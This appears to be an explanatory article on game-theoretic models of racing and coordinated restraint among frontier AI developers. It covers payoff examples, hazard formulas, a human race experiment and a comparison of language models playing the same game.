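# Racing and coordinated restraint in frontier AI development

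## What are racing and coordinated restraint in AI development?

Racing in AI development means building more capable systems as fast as possible because a rival may otherwise get ahead. Coordinated restraint means that several developers or countries slow down or stop together, under a shared understanding, an agreement or a law. The heads of the leading companies say that competing this fast raises the risk of a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI systems, but that no company can realistically slow down alone. Economists have begun to model this problem using game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and the mathematics of risk.

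### The frontier developers and what a lead is worth

A frontier developer is a company or state project building AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2026, three American companies fit this description most clearly: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). According to Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models, matter less in the market than these three. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are close behind, and the best of them are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

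The most visible reward for being ahead is money. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock-market debut, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $17 billion of revenue against OpenAI's $10 billion, and it now collects 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. Pejic argues that cash in this industry turns almost directly into better models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes this as a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run the systems), and compute produces better AI. If the loop is strong, a small lead grows into a large one.

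The advantage of an early lead may not be that strong. Anthropic started 2025 with about $1 billion in annual revenue, well behind OpenAI, but had overtaken it by the summer of 2026, which is evidence against the idea that leaders stay ahead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said that Anthropic's own lead "could be fleeting" and that a winner-take-all market looked unlikely.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, gives developers another reason to think that a lead could last. Once AI does much of the research, the developer with the best AI also has the best researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines the full form as an AI system designing and developing its successor with no human help. Anthropic said that it had not reached that point. Claude was by then writing more than 80%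 of the code the company added to its software, but people still chose the goals. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that the process was starting to happen across the industry, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives this as one of two reasons for slowing down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds this acceleration into an economic model of the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with the first half of the capability gain taking about 15 months and the second half about three. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario and did not measure them, but they show why a lead of a few months might matter far more late in the race than early on.

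Anthropic's own position is awkward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with a warning that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. The warning deserves some discount because prospectuses list every way a business might fail. Still, Amodei's company tells investors it needs the same development that alarms him.

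### Four kinds of restraint

Unilateral restraint means that one developer slows or stops, whatever the others do. The developer can begin at once, without anyone's permission. Anthropic objects that a pause by one company would do little except change who the front-runner is. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow down a little too, but by less, so the industry gets only part of the safety that a rule for everyone would bring. A company can also take steps alone that barely slow it down. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, which makes restraint easier to check without slowing development.

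Voluntary shared restraint relies on an understanding among several companies, without legal backing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources as forms of it, and warns that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating even where it would clearly help. An agreement to develop more slowly is even more legally sensitive, because antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. Shared commitments may also place no limit on speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and doesn't restrict how fast anyone develops.

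A government can also restrain every developer in its country by setting a common limit on speed. Domestic companies then don't have to fear that another will exploit their caution, but foreign companies remain free to go faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models domestic developers moving at the pace that would suit them if they had no foreign rival, and finds that such a rival would overtake them after about 13.6 months. That pace is extreme, with only 0.06% of compute going to capability research, so the figure is a poor guide to milder rules, but restraint in only one country clearly helps foreign rivals.

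International restraint closes that gap by including developers from several countries, but it also requires the most from everyone involved. According to Anthropic, well-resourced developers in more than one country must agree to stop under the same conditions, each must be able to verify that the others have stopped, and somebody must decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who judges disputes. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and one that continued in secret might take the lead.

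### Pacing and pausing

A pause is a temporary stop to some or all capability development. Pacing means slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. Amodei stresses this difference. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) defines the distinction precisely. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed between those extremes. A firm level with safety research can pace by moving at exactly that speed, but a firm that has run ahead has to pause first and let safety research catch up. Pausing and pacing are therefore less separate in practice than in political argument, and Gan counts a pause as one way of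 pacing.

Moderate slowing also lengthens takeoff less than one might expect. When Gan cuts the share of compute going to capability research from 50% to 25%, the takeoff period grows from 18 months to only 22.1. The stock of compute keeps doubling every six months, so a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each stage.

### A two-company example

Suppose two companies each choose once between going slowly and racing, without knowing the other's choice. They are competing for a prize worth 100. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, so a company's expected payoff is its share of the prize multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens.

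In case A, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both companies go slowly, 25% if only one races and 40% if both race. Two slow companies expect 50 × 0.90 = 45 each. A lone racer expects 80 × 0.75 = 60, and its slower rival expects 20 × 0.75 = 15. Two racers expect 50 × 0.60 = 30 each. In case B, the prize is the same but racing is more dangerous.

| Choices | Catastrophe, case A | Payoffs, case A | Catastrophe, case B | Payoffs, case B |
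|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 10% | 45 each | 10% | 45 each |
| One races | 25% | 60 for the racer, 15 for the other | 50% | 40 for the racer, 10 for the other |
| Both race | 40% | 30 each | 60% | 20 each |

In case A, if a company's rival goes slowly, the company gets 60 by racing and 45 by going slowly. If the rival races, the company gets 30 by racing and 15 by going slowly. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 30 each when they could have had 45 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when neither company is reckless or misinformed. Promising to go slowly would not help on its own, because each company would gain by breaking its promise.

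In case B, each company does best by matching its rival. If the rival goes slowly, going slowly brings 45 and racing brings 40. If the rival races, going slowly brings 10 and racing brings 20. This is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Going slowly is the better bet only if a company thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two thirds.

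An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome can still be bad for everyone. Counting only equilibria in which each company makes a definite choice, Case A has one, in which both race. Case B has two, one in which both race and one in which both go slowly.

Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma in its July 2026 article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked that January whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he said "I think so," which is how a company in a stag hunt would answer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which quotes him, derives both situations from a single model. When the danger is low relative to the profits from going further, a firm keeps developing whatever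 its rival does. When the danger is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

The size of the prize for leading matters as much as the danger. If a lone racer in case A took 60 of the prize instead of 80, it would expect 60 × 0.75 = 45, the same as it would get by going slowly. It would then gain nothing by racing, even though racing would be no safer than before. So whether restraint could hold depends partly on whether the market is winner-take-all, which is in doubt.

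A model in which two companies each choose once is a drastic simplification, because real developers can watch each other and change course. The payoffs also count only the companies' losses, although the catastrophe would harm everyone.

### Hazard

The example gives each choice a single probability of catastrophe. Models that cover a period of time instead use a hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe occurs given that it has not yet occurred. Adding up the hazard over the period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. This probability is lower than H because a catastrophe can only happen to a world that has so far escaped one. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

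The total hazard and the chance of catastrophe are nearly equal when both are low, but the gap between them widens as they rise. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39, and halving that hazard lowers the chance to 50%, not 37.5%.

Gan divides the danger by source into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard accrues for as long as a system of a given capability is in use, just as every night in a house with faulty wiring adds some risk of fire, even if nobody touches anything. Step hazard comes from each advance to a new and untested capability. It resembles the risk of tasting unfamiliar wild mushrooms, which comes with each new species. Waiting a week between tastings helps only if one spends the week learning about mushrooms.

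In Gan's model, the hazard at any moment is (h + k × speed) × e^(−S), where h is the state hazard at the current capability, k is the danger per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both the state hazard and the step hazard. A year of safety research at the model's normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. If nobody learned anything, slower development would leave the total step hazard unchanged and add months of state hazard. Slowing down therefore lowers the total risk in this model only if people use the extra time to learn more about safety.

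It also depends on which hazard dominates, and Fudenberg and Koh's two models make opposite assumptions about this. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends as soon as the firms stop, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, systems that are ahead of safety research stay dangerous during a pause until the research catches up.

Disputes about restraint often conflate three questions: whether restraint is stable, meaning that nobody gains by abandoning it; how much risk it removes; and whether it is worth the benefits it delays or forgoes. In case A, going slowly together cuts the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points but would not last without enforcement. A pledge that requires no real sacrifice may last for decades and remove very little risk. Neither the table nor the hazard formula counts the benefits lost to restraint, such as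 earlier medical cures. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

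## Why would developers race towards a danger they share?

In the two-company example, each company could only go slowly or race, but real developers choose how much caution to give up. Several formal models show how rational developers could give up a great deal of it, even when a mistake could kill everyone, including their own staff. The models differ on whether a worse danger would make developers more careful. Researchers have also begun to test how people and AI systems behave in simple races of this kind.

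### Giving up safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model on which much later work builds. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

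A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of its closest follower by a gap d. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Overtaking is then worth about s − d to the follower. Losing is worth s × (1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The follower overtakes if

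s − d > s × (1 − e), or equivalently s > d/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety at d/e, or at 1 if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%. The follower's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or loses, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing, so it would overtake. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%.

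The leader takes all of this risk to stay ahead of a follower that never overtakes it. Closer races are more dangerous. With enmity at 0.5, widening the gap between them from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by sharing technology or merging projects, and favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners saves little time.

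In the model, every precaution slows a team down. If customers pay for reliable systems, some safety work pays for itself and the trade-off is milder. The model is also a single-step race, like the two-company example. Fudenberg and Koh point out that teams in such a race cannot watch each other and slow down together.

### Would a larger danger deter?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a worse disaster does make teams more careful, although the scale they use makes this hard to see. Enmity measures how much a team loses when a rival wins, as a share of what it loses in a disaster. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 20 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is then 80/100, or 0.8. If the team instead values a disaster at −900, enmity is 80/1,000, or 0.08. With a gap of 0.2, the leader can now choose complete safety and still win, because the follower would rather lose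 than risk a disaster.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people can. Whoever deploys first pays a cost, I. With probability p the AI is safe and the first player collects a prize, V. Otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

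- for the player who goes first, pV − (1 − p)D − I
- for the player who follows, −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/p, however large D is.

If p = 0.8, I = 10, D = 100 and V = 30, the player who goes first expects 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and the follower expects −20. Each would therefore rather go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. With the same p, I and D, players prefer going first to following once the prize V passes 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only once V passes 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D grows to 1,000, the bottom of the region stays at 12.5 and the top rises to 262.5, so a larger catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected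 loss.

The two models differ because they make different assumptions about how a player's own choice affects the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a follower can overtake the leader only by being less safe, so its decision makes disaster more likely. In Tan's race, the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever goes first, and if one player waits, the other deploys anyway. If the rival would wait too, the player should compare −6 with 0, or with the payoff from a safer deployment later, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect the choice.

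Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each player must take the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first, much as in the stag hunt. Tan's result is therefore best read as describing a race in which nobody believes a rival would wait. It does not show that developers must end up in such a race.

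The cancellation also requires both players to be equally safe. Suppose one player thinks that its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Going first then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.1 × D to that player. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If D is 100, the premium is 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so the player would go first for any prize, however small. In this case, a larger danger speeds up the race. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the same arithmetic, a developer that trusted its rival's precautions more than its own would have a reason to wait.

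Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules or changed the prize. That seems too strong. Tan treats a warning shot as information about D, but developers could also learn from it that their own systems are less safe than they thought. If p fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the prize needed to make players want to go first would double, from 12.5 to 25.

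Tan's proposed remedies delay deployment by changing how the two payoffs differ. One is to share the prize. In the example with D = 100, guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would delay deployment until the prize reached 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two players jointly. Another is to make the first player post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys an unsafe system. The deposit would have to be 2 × D to have the same effect, because each of the two players would lose D in a catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still delay deployment somewhat.

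### More competitors

Adding competitors usually makes these races more dangerous. The reason is clearest in the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. But the cut only causes harm if that team wins, which is less likely when there are more teams. Each team therefore has more incentive to cut safety as the field grows. If capabilities vary between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2.

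When teams know each other's capabilities, extra teams add danger by shrinking the expected gap between the top two. But extra teams can reduce danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With capabilities between 0 and 5 and enmity of 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 3% probability of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five.

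*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that divide their resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. Dividing the same total resources among more firms is alone enough to shift a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the risk of doom when it arrives is higher.

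Above a critical market size, firms in this model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is close to Tan's suicide region, although the firms here choose how to spend money and Tan's players choose when to deploy. The similarity offers some reassurance that the result does not depend on one set of equations, but both models assume that dropping out gives a firm no protection.

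Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that restricting firms' resources, for example by limiting compute, can increase the risk of doom. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers that risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. With few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain.

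The model can explain why companies that race also ask for regulation. A common rule relieves each firm of the pressure to match its rivals, so a firm can support one out of self-interest. A firm that could credibly commit to slowing down might also lead its rivals to do the same, so the ability to commit is itself valuable.

Armstrong and colleagues also recommend encouraging teams to merge. Neither model includes the possible downsides of a merger, such as higher prices or a single company with enormous power. Both give only the direction of the effect, though Gan quantifies competition during the takeoff period.

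### Knowing where rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals often intensifies a race, even though a developer that knows it is well ahead can take more care. The table applies their formulas to teams with capabilities between 0 and 2 and enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Probability of disaster, two teams | Probability of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
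| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, while a leader that knows every team's capability takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. Total ignorance is the safest condition in this model, but either of the other two conditions can be the more dangerous. For example, with two teams, capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster is 42% when teams know every team's capability and 56% when each knows only its own.

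These results assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, and the chance that state 1 wins is

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)),

where e is the constant from the hazard formula and not enmity, k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores after subtracting safety, and m measures how decisive a lead is. If state 1 is ahead by 0.2, it wins about 55% of the time when m is 1 and 98% of the time when m is 20.

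A race is more decisive when a smaller lead is enough to win it. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness reduces the danger. When states learn each other's capabilities, some find they are far apart and compete less, while others find they are nearly level and abandon most of their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues' warning that information can increase the danger therefore applies mainly to highly decisive races.

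The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, illustrates how uncertainty about a rival's progress can drive a race. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to continue partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

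It is hard to say how decisive a lead in the AI race is. Anthropic's rise past OpenAI suggests that leads have mattered little so far, but recursive self-improvement could make them matter more. Tan expects the value of openness also to change as a race goes on. Reliable monitoring lets a leader relax while its rival is still far from being able to deploy. Near the end, a rival that learns from monitoring that it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore wants monitoring to come with a promise to share the prize.

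Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. This version fits AI better, because a company in second place usually still releases its system.

### How people play

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict. They paired strangers online, with each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. They could see all of each other's earlier choices. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round, so its expected length was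 nine rounds.

Each player earned 1 point if both chose a safe move and 2 points if both chose an unsafe one. If their moves differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The player who was furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Unsafe moves also increased the risk of a personal setback. The risk equalled the share of moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Only a winner or a tied player faced this risk, and a player who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race.

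These rules reward a small amount of unsafe play even when the maximum risk is 90%. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins and earns 110.4 points with a 10% risk of losing them, an expected value of about 99. If both players always play unsafe, each expects only 6.8 points when the maximum risk is 90%, but about 61 when it is 10%. That is slightly more than they would earn by always playing safe, so unsafe play in the 10% treatment is hardly a failure of cooperation.

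Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. From the second round onwards, players chose the unsafe move 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand with a choice among six lotteries, did not predict how they raced either.

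The higher rate at 10% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing how people played in the others. South Africans made up 69% of its players but 23% of those in the 60% treatment. The differences between treatments are no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, other personal traits and the course of the race.

A rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would play unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis designed after the registered predictions had failed. In the registered regression, which allows each pair its own typical level of unsafe play, the estimated effect was less than half that in the closest exploratory version and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore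 reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, is even weaker. When both players had just played safe, players were less likely to play unsafe the further ahead they were, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. For players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimated relationship was the reverse.

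The experiment differs from the AI race mainly in who bears the danger. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas the models in this section assume that a catastrophe hurts everyone. The results are therefore evidence about how competition tempts people to gamble with their own winnings. They cannot show whether people would hold back to protect others, or whether a shared danger would play no part in their reasoning, as in Tan's model.

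### How language models play

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. They collected 60 sequences of play from each of seven models and compared the first five rounds with those of the 340 people who had finished the original experiment.

| Player | Share of unsafe moves, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
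| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The remaining model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Individual people varied far more than any one model did. A computer analysis sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fit one of two patterns, and in both of these the two players began with safe moves. The models played against copies of themselves, so a model that opened safely always faced an opponent that did the same. The Claude models' low rates might rise after a few games against Gemini.

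Neither people nor AI models behaved as theory predicts. Pham and colleagues rebuilt a simulation from the original study. Its players gradually copy whichever strategies earn most, and its main version predicts unsafe play 99.2% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98.0% at 60% and only 1.9% at 90%. People's behaviour barely changed between 60% and 90%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, never played unsafely at any of the three risk levels when the researchers described the game as a technology race. When they used other stories to describe the same game, its rate of unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33%.

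Qwen also had trouble following the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time and expected payoffs only 16.7%. These results from one weak model are little evidence of whether Claude Opus 5 understood what it was doing, but they do show that a sensible-looking series of moves is poor evidence of strategy.

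In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although most of the formal models suggest it would. The effect of falling behind depended on the instructions. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. After the researchers described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it played unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. AI systems that help run companies may one day make real choices like these, but the results so far depend too much on wording to predict what they would choose.

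Unlike real developers, players in both versions of the game cannot talk, sign an agreement or ask a regulator to bind them both, which makes restraint harder. But they see every move their rival has made, which makes restraint easier than it is for real developers, who can hide training runs.

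## When would competing developers slow down without being forced to?

Developers that can see each other's speed and respond to it might hold back without an agreement or a law. A company may gain nothing by racing if it knows that its rival will speed up as soon as it does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would hold back in this way.

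### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and a firm that races for a year gains one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier, the capability of the leading firm, is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

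Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB),

where α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so firms that advance together both earn more.

Suppose α is 0.20, β is 0.10 and g is 0.5, and firms discount future profit at 0.15 a year. The hazard is 0.08 a year whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Each firm starts at the threshold.

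If both firms pace at speed 0.5, their profits grow at 0.05 a year and they face no danger. Each firm's future is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times its current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow at 0.10 a year, but the hazard of 0.08 a year lowers the value of future profit just as a higher discount rate would. Each firm's future is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + 0.08), or about 7.7 times its current annual profit, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 55%.

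### Why a shared gain is not enough

Both firms would rather pace together than race together, but that alone does not make pacing stable. The table gives the value of a firm's future, as a multiple of its current annual profit, if each firm had to fix its speed forever on the first day.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 10 | 4.3 |
| Firm races | 12.5 | 7.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed, and each immediately sees what the other is doing. If one firm starts to race, its rival starts racing a moment later. The first firm then gets 7.7, not the 12.5 it would get if its rival kept pacing, so it does better to keep pacing itself and get 10.

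Racing can be self-sustaining too. A firm whose rival will race no matter what gets 7.7 by racing and 4.3 by holding back. Whether the firms end up with 10 or 7.7 therefore depends on what each expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always moves at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it draws level. A firm that is ahead may race for a while, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, they race until they reach the threshold, then move at speed g. If they are above the threshold, they pause to let safety research catch up, unless the wait would be too long.

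In the example, two firms that are level will wait at most 2.3 years for safety research to catch up. If it needs longer, both prefer to race on and accept the danger. So in this model, firms will slow down voluntarily only if they do it before they get too far ahead of safety research.

### Three regions

Which strategies are stable depends on the effective hazard. The actual hazard may rise as the frontier gets further ahead of safety, and the effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. In the example the hazard is constant, so the effective hazard is 0.08.

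- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α**, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − g)α**, pacing is an equilibrium and the racing strategy is not.

The cutoffs come from comparing the hazard a firm avoids with the profit growth it gives up. A firm moving at speed g gives up 1 − g units of capability a year. If it slows down alone, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down too, it gets back (1 − g)β, because the rival takes less of its business. In the example, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.10, so a hazard of 0.08 falls in the middle region.

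If the hazard were 0.04, racing together would be worth 11.1 and pacing together still 10. Neither firm would want to pace, even though racing carries a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. Both firms get what they prefer, so this is not a failure to cooperate with each other. The rest of the world loses, but its losses do not appear in the firms' profits. If each firm's leaders minded a disaster as much as losing another six years of current profit, joint pacing would again be worth more to them than joint racing.

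In the middle region, a firm that is slightly ahead can slow down to see whether its rival will too, at little loss if the rival doesn't. Suppose the firm is at the threshold with a lead of half a unit. If it paces while its rival races, the rival needs a year to catch up, and nobody is in danger during that year because the leader sets the frontier. The leader's future is worth 9.5 if the rival then paces as well and 7.5 if the rival keeps racing, compared with 7.7 if the leader never slows down. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader sees more than about a 7% chance that its rival will join in. A firm that is level with its rival can't do this, because the rival would keep raising the frontier.

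Nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for AI, but fast-growing profits work against restraint. If a year of racing doubled both firms' profits, α − β would be 0.69 and the lower cutoff would be 0.35. Firms that cared only about profit would race unless the chance of catastrophe was at least 29% a year. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than twofold a year. The model is hard to apply to such growth, though, because it requires firms to discount future profit faster than their joint profits grow.

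### Faster safety research and more patience

With faster safety research, firms give up less growth when they pace themselves to the threshold. Only g changes between rows of the table, and joint racing is worth 7.7 in all of them.

| Speed of safety research, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Value of joint pacing | Stable at a hazard of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 7.1 | Racing only |
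| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10 | Both |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 14.3 | Pacing only |

This effect is weaker if the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows as capability rises above it. Racing may then remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as racing. With the example's other numbers, racing remains an equilibrium whenever the hazard rises by less than 0.01 per unit of capability above the threshold.

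Patience matters only when the danger grows as the race goes on. Suppose g is 0.5 again and the hazard rises from zero by 0.01 for each year of racing. At a discount rate of 0.15, the effective hazard is 0.064 and both strategies are stable. At a discount rate of 0.30, firms care less about the later, more dangerous years, so the effective hazard falls to 0.037 and only racing is stable.

In this model, the firms cannot speed up safety research themselves, and they know exactly where the threshold is. Both assumptions are unrealistic. The second favours pacing, because real developers cannot be sure that any given speed is free of danger. If pacing still carried a hazard of 0.03 a year, it would be worth 7.7, the same as racing.

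### Hidden models

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so rivals see progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model as a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible only when it is deployed. A firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

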